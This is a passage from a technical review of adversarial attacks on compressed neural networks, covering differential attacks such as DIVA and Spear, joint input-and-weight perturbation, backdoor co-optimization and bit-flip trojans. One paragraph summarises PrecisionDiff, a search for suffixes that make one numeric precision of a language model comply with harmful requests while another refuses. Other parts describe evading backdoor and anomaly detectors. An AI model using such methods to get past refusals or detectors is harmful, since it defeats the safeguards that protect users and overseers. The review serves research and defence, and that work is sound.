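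DIVA can find images on which the two models compute quite different scores, not just images that fall narrowly between their decision boundaries. In one example, the reference model labelled an altered photograph of a pineapple correctly with 76.1% confidence, while the 8-bit model called it a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2% confidence. These probabilities imply that the margin between the scores for the two labels differed by at least 2.5 between the models. Rounding may not account for all of that difference, because the fine-tuning also changed the weights.

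Pruned models differed more from their originals, with instability between 17.1% and 33.5%. DIVA succeeded against them on at least 97.8% of images, but ordinary PGD did nearly as well. An attacker gains less from searching for differences between two versions when they differ this much.

### Why replaying the input reveals nothing

Hao and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition model trained on 150 people. It was 99.4% accurate at full precision and 99.0% in 8 bits, and DIVA succeeded on 98% of the test images. The finished 8-bit model ran on the type of processor found in phones. The software running it provided no gradients, so the attack used gradients from the simulated 8-bit model used in training. For one altered photograph of Nicolas Cage, the reference model identified him correctly with 93.4% confidence, while the deployed model identified him as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence.

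Suppose a camera makes this error and the operator replays the photograph on the reference model, which gives the right name. Since the picture also looks normal, the operator would probably conclude that the camera is faulty or the complaint is mistaken. Adding the photograph to the reference model's training data would barely help, because its loss there is already only about 0.07. To reproduce the error, the operator needs the version of the model that ran on that camera, which may be one of thousands in use and may be out of date.

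### Adversarial training and overlapping errors

Hao and colleagues tested whether adversarial training of the reference model protects its 8-bit copy. They took a publicly available, adversarially trained ResNet50, quantized it and attacked the pair at the same $\epsilon$. Ordinary PGD fooled the 8-bit model but not the reference model on 10.5% of images, and DIVA with $c = 5$ did so on 12.8%.

A better choice of $c$ weakens this result. With $c = 1.5$, which the paper calls the best value, DIVA's reported success rate is "10.1% higher" than PGD's. For this value to be the best, the figure must mean percentage points, which puts DIVA's success at about 20.6%, still far below the 92.3% to 97% on ordinary models.

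They suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region between the two models' decision boundaries, because both models have learned to handle worst-case inputs. Let $A_R$ and $A_D$ be the sets of perturbations within $\epsilon$ that fool the reference and deployed models. DIVA needs a perturbation that is in $A_D$ but not in $A_R$. Such perturbations can become rare because $A_D$ shrinks, or because $A_R$ covers more of it.

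The deployed model's accuracy suggests that overlap matters a great deal. The 8-bit model classified only 22.63% of images correctly under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA with $c = 5$. It therefore got more than three quarters of the attacked images wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway. The reference model usually got these images wrong too, so an operator replaying one would usually see the error. Adversarial training made the attack easier to notice but did not make the deployed model safe at this $\epsilon$.

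The evidence comes from one network, and the robust model was quantized with different software from the others, so the conversion may have caused part of the drop. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable perturbation exists.

### Spear

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spear*, train a neural network to produce the perturbations instead of optimizing each one separately. A second network, the detector, tries to tell altered images from originals, which pushes the first to keep its changes small. The training loss is

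$$\alpha_1 P(x) + \frac{\alpha_2}{P(x+\delta)} + \beta_1 K(x) + \frac{\beta_2}{K(x+\delta)} + \gamma A$$

$P$ measures how much the two versions' predicted labels differ, $K$ measures how much their full sets of probabilities differ, and $A$ is the loss from the detector. The Greek letters are weights. Minimizing the reciprocals makes the versions disagree on altered images. The method applies to pruned models and to several number formats, including 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

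On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues report that Spear lowered the compressed models' accuracy about as much as standard attacks, or more, with little effect on the original models. They also attacked object detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The compressed detectors' average precision, a measure of how well they find and label objects, was 0.9 to 3.8 points lower under Spear than under PGD. The COCO results don't include Spear's effect on the uncompressed detectors, so they show that Spear is stronger than PGD against compressed detectors, but not that it harms them more than the originals.

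Yu and colleagues don't compare Spear with DIVA. Spear reduced an 8-bit ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.3% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, while DIVA fooled a different 8-bit ResNet-50 on 97.0% of images at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.03. If both papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, DIVA appears considerably stronger, although it was tested only on images that the models initially classified correctly.

### Searching for disagreement without gradients

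Software engineers have long tested programs by giving two implementations the same inputs and looking for different outputs, a method called differential testing. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to an image classifier and its compressed version, using only the models' output probabilities. Its tool, DFLARE, repeatedly blurs an image or adds noise to it. DFLARE keeps each change that widens the gap between the two models' confidence or produces a new pattern of outputs, and stops when the models assign different labels.

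DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image for all 21 pairs of models tested, using about 25 queries on average. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, needed about 3,600 queries and succeeded on only 12% to 21% of starting images for the ImageNet models. DFLARE's success rate isn't comparable with DIVA's, because DFLARE's alterations don't have to stay within a small $\epsilon$ and any disagreement counts as a success, whichever model is right.

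The number of queries needed to find a disagreement also indicates how different two versions are. Tian and colleagues pruned a different layer in each of 13 copies of one network. Every copy's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's, but DFLARE found disagreements much faster when the pruned layer was near the input. Standard attacks can miss such differences. In a preliminary test on three compressed models for handwritten digits, an average of only 18.6 in 10,000 images made with FGSM and C&W caused the original and compressed versions to disagree.

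Differential attacks also work on language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in two number formats and searched for text that, when added to a harmful request, made one copy comply while the other refused. Like DIVA, their method, PrecisionDiff, optimizes a combined loss with one term for each copy. Averaged over four models, it succeeded for 84.0% of requests when the copies used two different 16-bit floating-point formats, and for 99.5% when they used 16-bit and 8-bit integers. On Llama-2 7B, the joint search succeeded for 68% of requests, compared with 8% for a search using only one copy. The researchers judged each reply by its first sentence, so they measured whether a copy began to comply but not how harmful its full answer was.

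### Replaying and comparing versions

The simplest countermeasure is to replay a suspect input on the version that produced the error. This requires the operator to record which build each device runs and keep a copy of each build. Because the same 8-bit model can give different answers on different chips, the replay should also use the same arithmetic routines as the device.

An operator can also look for attacks before anyone complains, by comparing the two versions' answers to a sample of incoming images. A successful DIVA image always makes the versions disagree, but comparing labels alone would also flag at least 6% to 8% of ordinary images on the models of Hao and colleagues. Comparing confidence should work better, because the two versions' confidence in the true label differed by an average of 7.9 percentage points for ordinary images and 56.6 to 72.4 for DIVA images. The operator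 won't know the true label, but can compare the probabilities that both versions give to the deployed model's answer.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested a similar detector for speech recognition. It runs a model at three floating-point precisions and flags recordings whose transcripts differ. The probability that the detector scored an adversarial recording higher than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance, was above 0.90 for two of the four architectures and between 0.75 and 0.86 for the others. When the attacker optimized the perturbation for all three precisions at once, every attack succeeded and this probability fell to about 0.48.

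An attacker can evade the comparison the same way on images by fooling both versions. The attack is then no longer differential, and replaying the image on the reference model reproduces the error.

### Training the versions to agree

Developers can also reduce the disagreement between the two versions. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) address "negative flips", which are inputs that an old model classified correctly and a new one gets wrong. They train the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old one got right. The same approach could make a compressed model agree more with its reference model without copying all of the reference model's mistakes. Cidon and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to tolerate variation between devices cut instability by 75%.

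DIVA searches for whatever disagreement remains between two models, so less disagreement on ordinary images doesn't show how a model would fare against it. Tian and colleagues came closer to testing a defense against such a search. They trained a small network on inputs found by their own search, DFLARE, to predict the original model's label from the compressed model's output probabilities. Adding this network corrected up to 48.48% of the disagreements and made DFLARE less effective against the repaired models. Yu and colleagues mention initial results in which adversarial training on Spear's images made compressed models more robust, but leave a full study to later work.

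## Robustness to simultaneous changes in inputs and weights

DIVA exploits the differences compression leaves between two models, but an attacker who can also alter the weights doesn't depend on them. In their study of "non-singular" robustness, Tsai and colleagues set separate bounds on changes to the input ($\epsilon_x$) and the weights ($\epsilon_w$), derived a limit on the damage an attacker can do within those bounds, and then attacked a small network by changing both.

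They measure the damage by the pairwise margin, the difference between the scores of two classes:

$$f^{ij}(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$$

If $i$ is the correct class, the attack succeeds if it makes this margin negative for any $j$.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

Take a network with four layers, and suppose that the attacker can alter the input and the weights of the second layer:

$$f(x) = W^4 \rho\big(W^3 \rho\big(W^2 \rho(W^1 x)\big)\big)$$

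The function $\rho$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so only the matrices can amplify an error. Let $\|W\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix $W$, and let $z^1$ be the first layer's output for the original image.

1. Each input value moves by at most $\epsilon_x$, so each output of the first layer moves by at most $\epsilon_x \|W^1\|_\infty$.
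2. The second layer adds an error of its own. Changing each of its weights by up to $\epsilon_2$ shifts a weighted sum of the original values $z^1$ by at most $\epsilon_2 \|z^1\|_1$, where $\|z^1\|_1$ is the sum of those values.
3. The second layer also passes on the error from the first, but through altered weights. If the layer has $d$ inputs, its largest row sum can grow from $\|W^2\|_\infty$ to $\|W^2\|_\infty + d\,\epsilon_2$. Each of its outputs therefore moves by at most
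$$\eta = \epsilon_2 \|z^1\|_1 + \epsilon_x \|W^1\|_\infty \big(\|W^2\|_\infty + d\,\epsilon_2\big)$$
4. The third layer multiplies this by at most $\|W^3\|_\infty$.
5. The margin depends on the difference between two rows of the last matrix, so it moves by at most $\eta\, \|W^3\|_\infty \|W^4_i - W^4_j\|_1$.

Theorem 1 of Tsai and colleagues states the same result for a network of $L$ layers in which the attacker alters layer $N$. For any layer but the last, the margin moves by at most

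$$\|W^L_i - W^L_j\|_1 \prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} \|W^k\|_\infty \Big\{ \epsilon_N \|z^{N-1}\|_1 + \epsilon_x \prod_{m=1}^{N-1} \|W^m\|_\infty \big(\|W^N\|_\infty + d_N \epsilon_N\big) \Big\}$$

The two bounds multiply in the cross term, which contains $d_N\, \epsilon_N\, \epsilon_x$. Its size relative to the ordinary input term is $d_N \epsilon_N / \|W^N\|_\infty$, which is the weight bound divided by the average magnitude of the weights in the row with the largest absolute sum. If that average is 0.05 and $\epsilon_N$ is 0.01, the cross term adds 20% to the input's contribution.

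In Theorem 2, the attacker can alter every layer, so each matrix in the product grows in this way. If the matrices in three hidden layers each grow by 20%, the input's contribution rises by 73%.

### How loose the bound is

The bound holds for every network of this type, but in a deep network it is usually far above any damage an attacker could do. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs with weights of magnitude 0.1. The row sum is 10, so the bound grows tenfold with every layer. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, and their typical size would not grow. An attacker can do more damage than random errors would, but can reach the bound only if no errors cancel at any layer, which one set of changes can rarely achieve.

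Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, call the weight-only bounds from the same team "pessimistic" for this reason. They derive a different bound, which multiplies the size of the weight change by the network's sensitivity to its weights. Even this bound can be loose. They pruned a ResNet-18 that they had trained to misbehave after pruning, and tracked the margin of one input, which started at 2.55. With 16% of the weights removed, the margin had fallen by 1.3, while the bound allowed a fall of 57.8. With 17% removed, the margin had fallen by 5.4, while the bound allowed 72.9, and the label changed. They estimated the sensitivity only at the starting weights, so a strict guarantee could be looser still.

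Their bound came much closer to the true value on a ten-layer network without ReLUs. There, they could multiply the later matrices together before measuring the product, which accounts for cancellation between layers. Tsai and colleagues ignore this cancellation because they measure each matrix separately and multiply the results.

A loose bound can still be useful in training, because shrinking it tends to make the network less sensitive, even if the bound remains too large to guarantee anything about a particular image.

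### The joint attack and the training loss

To measure robustness directly, Tsai and colleagues extended PGD to both factors. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the weights, and moves both:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_x}\big(x^t + \alpha_x\, \text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta^t, x^t, y)\big)$$
$$\theta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_w}\big(\theta^t + \alpha_w\, \text{sign}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^t, x^t, y)\big)$$

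The attack starts from the original image and weights and takes 100 steps, with a step size of 0.01 for pixels and 0.0005 for weights. A single backward pass gives both gradients, so a joint step takes little more compute than an ordinary one.

Tsai and colleagues also turned Theorem 2 into a training loss:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha \max_{y' \ne y} \tau^{y'y} + \beta \max_{y' \ne y} \zeta^{y'y}(x)$$

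$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, or the loss on PGD images if the developer uses adversarial training. The term $\zeta$ is the most that weight changes alone can move the margin. $\tau$ is the most that the input change can add once the weights have changed, so it contains the products of the two bounds. Both $\zeta$ and $\tau$ are explicit formulas in the weights, so the developer can reduce them by gradient descent without running an attack on the weights.

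### The MNIST experiment

The test network classified MNIST digits and had four dense layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, with about 111,000 weights in total. Tsai and colleagues trained versions of it in five ways and ran the joint attack on each at many combinations of $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_w$. They plotted accuracy as a surface over the two perturbation sizes. Along two edges of the surface, one of the sizes is zero, so the attack changes only the inputs or only the weights. The rest of the surface shows joint attacks. They summarized each model by the volume under its surface, which they call the AUC (area under the curve).

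The adversarially trained model withstood input perturbations but was less robust to weight changes than the standard model. The model trained against weight changes was only slightly better than the standard one against input perturbations, even though its loss also included a mild input penalty. The best model combined adversarial training with the $\beta$ term, and its AUC was about 24% higher than with adversarial training alone. It also beat a model trained with both penalties but no adversarial images.

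The penalty may not account for all of the 24%. Tsai and colleagues used an $\epsilon_x$ of 0.09 for plain adversarial training, but 0.08 and 0.03 for the two versions with the $\beta$ term. If adversarial training makes models more sensitive to weight changes, training with a smaller $\epsilon_x$ should have less of this effect. The AUC also depends on how far the map extends along each axis, because a wider range of weight changes favors models that resist them.

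One reason to be careful with the finding that adversarial training made the weights more fragile is that gradient masking could make a very confident standard model look more robust than it is.

Robustness to weight changes within a per-weight bound also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, the owner can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. For example, a network with one unit per layer, an input of 1 and both weights equal to 1 has an output of 1, and lowering each weight by 0.05 reduces it to 0.90. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the output is still 1, but the same change reduces it to 0.50. A difference in measured robustness between two training methods could therefore come partly from how they distribute weight sizes across layers.

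A later experiment avoids both problems. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set randomly chosen weights to zero to imitate memory cells stuck at zero. This method needs no gradients, and rescaling the layers does not affect it. They used a network with three convolutional layers, again on MNIST. Clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. This suggests that the finding of Tsai and colleagues for worst-case changes also holds for random faults.

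Dangarikar and Merkel also measured how accuracy varied with both factors for adversarially trained networks with different amounts of pruning. The table shows averages over five runs, with PGD at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% | 91.17% | 70.41% | 60.47% |
| 20% | 98.35% | 92.25% | 80.89% | 71.07% |
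| 40% | 98.32% | 91.26% | 93.60% | 81.07% |
| 60% | 98.39% | 92.32% | 89.10% | 78.95% |
| 80% | 98.33% | 89.59% | 72.36% | 54.82% |

In every row, faults and PGD together reduce accuracy by 2.8 to 8.8 percentage points more than the sum of their separate reductions. This interaction is small when measured in accuracy, and the data are noisy. For the unpruned network with 40% faults, the standard deviation across runs was about 30 points, so accuracy depends heavily on which weights fail. The noise also makes it hard to say whether moderate pruning helped. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude only that pruning did not clearly make the networks more sensitive to faults.

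Experiments on small MNIST networks show that robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, and that a model can gain one while losing the other. They don't establish how large the effect is in modern networks, which have many more layers and weights, as well as components such as normalization layers that Tsai and colleagues' network lacks. MNIST is also unusually easy. Networks can stay accurate on it at an $\epsilon_x$ of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 common for colour photographs.

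### Weight perturbation in larger networks

The most widely tested use of joint perturbation is as a training method. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) addresses a weakness of adversarial training, which is that the resulting robustness often doesn't extend to new images. One ResNet-18 withstood attacks on 84% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of the test images. The proposed remedy, AWP, trains the network to have a low loss even when an adversary has altered both the images and the weights:

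$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x_k + \delta_k,\, y_k)$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to the weights of layer $l$. Its size is limited to a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's size, which solves the rescaling problem. Each image gets its own perturbation $\delta_k$, but the images in a batch share one $v$. For each batch, the training software runs ten steps of PGD on the images and takes one step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes the training update at the altered weights, applies it, and removes the alteration. This adds about 8% to the training time.

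On CIFAR-10 at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, AWP raised the ResNet-18's best accuracy under PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. The gain was larger at the end of training, from 44.44% to 54.73%, because the network trained without AWP had lost robustness in the later epochs. AWP also improved a larger network's accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% with standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with a variant called TRADES, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains.

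These accuracies cover input attacks only. The same paper includes one joint measurement on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which compares weight changes in a random direction with changes in the worst direction found. The loss on attacked images rose sharply when the worst-case change was 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights. Random changes had an obvious effect only when they were as large as the weights themselves, which is 200 times the size of that worst-case change. Adversarially trained networks are thus fragile to chosen weight changes at this scale too, although the comparison doesn't show whether they are more fragile than standard ones.

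Training against weight changes doesn't always work. A companion paper on weight changes alone, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), describes training an MNIST network directly on worst-case weights. That network was 10% accurate at a weight bound of 0.001, compared with 70% for a standard network and 80% for one trained with a penalty derived from the margin bound. The training may have failed because it used a bound of 0.01 per weight, which is large enough to reduce a standard network to guessing. By comparison, AWP with a $\gamma$ of 0.005 would change weights with a typical size of 0.05 by only about 0.00025.

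Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, found a similar limit when preparing networks for analog chips, whose stored weights are noisy. They compared training with random weight noise to sharpness-aware minimization, which trains with weights shifted in the direction that most increases the loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, sharpness-aware minimization gave the best results when the chip's noise was small but did poorly when it was large. They attribute the poor results to vanishing gradients under large perturbations, and found that gradually increasing the perturbation during training helped.

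Jacobson and colleagues found that training with random noise worked better when the noise was stronger than that expected on the chip. At a noise level of 0.05, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained without noise fell from 79.3% to 56.2%. Training with noise of 0.05 raised accuracy under the same test noise to 70.4%, and training with 0.06 raised it to 71.0%. The study did not include attacks on the inputs. Neither it nor the AWP paper measures how accuracy varies under worst-case changes to both inputs and weights, so the evidence from larger networks covers only parts of what Tsai and colleagues measured on MNIST.

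### Does a per-weight bound describe real model changes?

A per-weight bound fits quantization in the sense that, without clamping, each quantized weight lies within half a step, $\epsilon_w = s/2$, of the original. *HyperSNN* (2023), which proposes compact networks for control tasks, describes quantization this way. If a network keeps the same label for every set of weights within the bound, rounding will not change that label.

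A joint attack with $\epsilon_w$ set to the rounding error reveals almost nothing about how a quantized model will typically behave, because rounding produces just one set of weights within that bound, and nobody chose it to do harm. In Tsai and colleagues' companion paper, a worst-case change of 0.001 per weight cut a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 58.73% to 13.08%. If a network's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, 8-bit rounding moves them by up to 0.002, twice as much, yet 8-bit networks usually lose little accuracy. The bound also doesn't cover the rounding of activations, which changes the computation and not the weights.

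Training against the bound can still help with coarse rounding. The same companion paper reports that 2-bit quantization reduced accuracy on MNIST by 85.1 percentage points for a standard network and by 28.7 points for one trained with the margin penalty.

A per-weight bound doesn't suit bit flips, because they change a few weights, sometimes enormously, and leave the rest unchanged. In the earlier 8-bit example, flipping the sign bit changed a weight by 12.8. A bound wide enough to include that flip would let the attacker change every other weight by the same amount. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that bit errors are much more severe than quantization errors. It instead limits the number of bits the attacker can flip, with at most one flip per weight. Training with this limit and a cap on the size of the weights reduced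 a classifier's error from over 90% to 26.22% when the attacker could choose up to 320 bits to flip.

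## When altered weights and altered inputs strengthen each other

An attacker who controls both the input and the weights can choose how much to change each. Pang and colleagues argue that a small change to one can replace a large change to the other. Their attack limits the side effects on other inputs, whereas the joint PGD of Tsai and colleagues limits the size of each weight change.

### Input model co-optimization

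The attacker has a set $T$ of target images and a wrong label $t_x$ for each. The attack, called input model co-optimization (IMC), looks for

$$\min_{\theta:\; S(\theta)\le\Delta} \; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \; \min_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_x,\, t_x)$$

where $S(\theta)$ measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original's on a reference set of other inputs. The attacker minimizes the loss because it is computed against the wrong label.

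The formula combines three aims. A low loss means the model gives the target images the intended wrong labels (Pang and colleagues call this efficacy). A small $\epsilon$ keeps each image close to the original (fidelity), and a small $\Delta$ confines the damage to the targets (specificity). The attacker can't fully achieve all three, because an unchanged model will still label an unchanged image correctly.

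Several familiar attacks are special cases. If $\Delta$ is zero and there is one target, the result is an ordinary adversarial example. If $\epsilon$ is zero, only the model changes and the attack is poisoning. In a backdoor attack, every image receives the same perturbation and the same wrong label.

Solving for the image and the weights at once is difficult, so Pang and colleagues replace the limits with penalties and alternate between two steps:

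1. Hold the model fixed and improve the image with PGD.
2. Hold the image fixed and retrain the model on its original training data mixed with copies of the image under the wrong label.

The process usually settles within 20 rounds. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights in the second step without accounting for the attacker's next adjustment to the image. If the image is the best one for the current weights, a small change to the weights alters the best achievable loss at the same rate as it alters the loss on that image. A small weight update that improves the attack on the current image therefore also improves the attack as a whole. PGD only approximates the best image, so the guarantee is also approximate.

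### Leverage

The experiments used four classifiers and 1,000 test images per dataset, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. Each altered model had a single target image. The table shows how much accuracy on other inputs fell when the model-only attack had to reach 90% confidence in the wrong label. The last two columns show the largest pixel changes allowed in a later test of adversarial retraining.

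| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost, model-only attack | Pixel limit, PGD | Pixel limit, IMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.23% | 0.12% | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 94.56% | 3.83% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Skin lesions | 88.18% | 1.62% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Traffic signs | 99.12% | 0.27% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Pang and colleagues found that a small input perturbation can substantially reduce the side effects of altering the model, and that tolerating some side effects can reduce the perturbation needed. They call this the leverage effect. On traffic signs, using 5% of the perturbation that the input-only attack needs cut side effects by more than 48% compared with the model-only attack. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the model-only attack's side effects cut the necessary perturbation by 37% compared with the input-only attack.

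The scale makes the traffic-sign result look larger than it is. The model-only attack lowered accuracy by just 0.27% there, so a cut of 0.48 on this scale reduces the loss by about 0.13 percentage points, a difference few owners would notice. Side effects were much larger on the ImageNet classes, but the trade-off was less favourable.

The way the two kinds of change strengthen each other may matter more for avoiding detection. On ImageNet, as the measured change to the input rose from 0 to 0.35, the share of attacks caught by a detector of unusual models fell from 63% to 44%. The shares caught by two detectors of unusual inputs rose from 17% to 53% and from 16% to 47%. An attacker who knows whether the victim checks for unusual models or unusual inputs can therefore shift more of the change to the one that isn't checked.

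### Amplification

The second claim is that changing both the input and the model achieves more than changing either alone. On the skin images, average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 with an input cost of 0.2 and about 0.4 with a model cost of 0.2. With both, it exceeded 0.8.

The combined attack changes both the input and the model, while the others change only one, so some advantage is unsurprising. But Pang and colleagues report that neither single attack reached an average confidence of 0.9 even at a cost of 1, while the combined attack could reach 1. Whether the extra confidence reflects an interaction between the two changes depends on the scale, because probabilities don't add up the way scores do.

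They then retrained each altered model adversarially, a precaution a careful buyer might take, and attacked it again. For skin images, the inputs prepared with the altered model still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, whereas PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time with a much larger perturbation. The paper describes the combined attack's perturbation as two orders of magnitude smaller, but its table lists limits of 0.001 for the combined attack and 0.03 for PGD, a factor of 30. For traffic signs, both attacks had the same limit.

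A pixel change of 0.001 is also too small to survive rounding to 8 bits in an ordinary image file, so the attacker would have to deliver the image in a more precise format. The small limit on pixel changes suggests that most of the attack's effect on the skin images came from the altered weights, and that retraining failed mainly because it left much of the poisoning in place. Adversarial retraining does not specifically target a false label trained into the weights.

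Pang and colleagues also applied co-optimization to TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack that designs its trigger first and then retrains the model. Retraining can change which neurons the trigger activates, so the trigger may no longer suit the final model. Co-optimization avoids this mismatch by optimizing the trigger and the model in turn. It raised the attack's success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points when the trigger was faint and 40% as wide as the image.

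The optimized backdoor was also harder to detect. The detector NeuralCleanse looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the model predict, while STRIP blends a suspect image with clean ones to see whether a trigger dominates the result. Pang and colleagues added penalties to the attack that made it evade both. Combining the two detectors improved STRIP's score by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

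### The geometric argument

Pang and colleagues explain leverage geometrically, using an image at a distance $h$ from a flat decision boundary between two classes. An input attack moves the image across the boundary. A model attack leaves the image where it is and pushes the boundary outwards until a bulge reaches it. Any other input inside the bulge also changes label, so the bulge's volume represents the side effects.

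Suppose the attacker moves the image a fraction $z$ of the way. The bulge then needs a height of only $(1-z)h$. If it is a shallow cap cut from a sphere in $d$ dimensions, its volume shrinks by a factor of about

$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

In three dimensions, moving the image 5% of the way cuts the volume by about 10%. In 50 dimensions, the number Pang and colleagues use in their illustration, it cuts the volume by about 73%. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the percentage cut in volume is always larger than the percentage of the distance the image moves. Amplification follows from the same geometry, because the image and the boundary each cover part of the distance.

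The proof depends on the assumed shape of the bulge. A spherical cap is widest at its base, so lowering it removes volume all around the edge. The volume of a column of fixed width is proportional to its height, so moving the image 5% of the way would reduce its volume by exactly 5%. The proof also assumes that other inputs are spread evenly through the bulge, that the loss is roughly linear near the image, and that the boundary changes nowhere else. Retraining a network can change the boundary elsewhere, because it adjusts weights that every input uses.

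The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and with that many, the formula predicts that even a tiny change to the image would eliminate the side effects entirely. The measured reduction on traffic signs was about half, which would fit roughly 25 dimensions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but the argument gives no way to determine the number in advance.

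### Triggers with a few flipped bits

The attacker in these experiments retrains the model before the victim receives it. An attacker who reaches a model only after deployment may be able to change just a few bits in memory, and must then take the trigger into account when choosing them.

Bai and colleagues designed their "hardly perceptible Trojan" for this situation. It applies the same noise and pixel shifts to every image, and flips bits only in the network's last layer. The ImageNet results described earlier are the most favourable of four:

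| Dataset and network | Input change only | Flips chosen afterwards | Joint optimization | Flips (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.0% | 90.5% | 91.1% | 6 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 64.7% | 74.6% | 78.0% | 26 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 10 |

On CIFAR-10, the input change accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, and the flips add only three or four points, partly because there is little left to gain. Together, the flips and joint optimization removed about a third of the failures left by the trigger alone in the first three rows, and 84% on ImageNet. Joint optimization beat the two-step version every time, but by less than a point on CIFAR-10.

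A few bit flips can strengthen a trigger with little effect on clean images because the last layer computes the target class's score as a weighted sum of features. In an 8-bit weight with a step size of 0.01, flipping the second-highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 0.64 to the weight. This raises the score by only 0.064 on clean images where the corresponding feature is 0.1, but by 3.2 when the trigger drives that feature up to 5. The attacker gains most by picking a weight and a trigger that act on the same feature. An attacker who chooses the trigger first may settle on features for which no single flip is as useful.

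*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* also suggests that an attack needs fewer bit flips when it changes the input too. Against an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, making the model misclassify one particular unaltered image took 7.37 flips on average and always succeeded. With a learned trigger, 3.4 flips were enough to redirect 95.63% of all images that carried it, but the attacker has to alter every image.

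### Flips that undo robust training

Bit flips can also make a model easier to attack without tying it to any trigger. Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, searched for flips that lower a network's robustness while preserving its clean accuracy. Their method estimates how flipping each bit would affect a measure of robustness and the loss on clean images, and keeps only the bits whose flips should reduce both. It then flips the most damaging of these, checks the result and repeats until robustness has fallen far enough or clean accuracy has fallen too far.

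They attacked four small 8-bit networks that they had trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Robustness here is a score from the DeepFool line of work, and a higher score means that a larger perturbation is needed to fool the network.

| Network | Flips | Clean accuracy, before / after | Robustness without TRADES | With TRADES | After the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.12% / 98.44% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
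| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.35% / 88.95% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.83% / 78.90% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.63% / 72.00% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

The flips removed 81% to 89% of the robustness that TRADES had added. An owner who monitored only clean accuracy would see a drop of less than one percentage point. This fits Tsai and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained weights can be fragile.

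The robustness score is a weakness of the study. Ghavami and colleagues define it using the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which they take to be proportional to the distance from the decision boundary. That gap can shrink without the boundary moving, for example if all the network's scores shrink by the same factor. Accuracy under attack at a fixed $\epsilon$ would show whether the network became easier to fool, but the paper doesn't report it. It does show individual perturbed images that the protected network labels correctly before the flips and wrongly afterwards, so at least some of the loss is real. Ghavami and colleagues used small networks and simulated the flips in software.

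### How feasible the flips are

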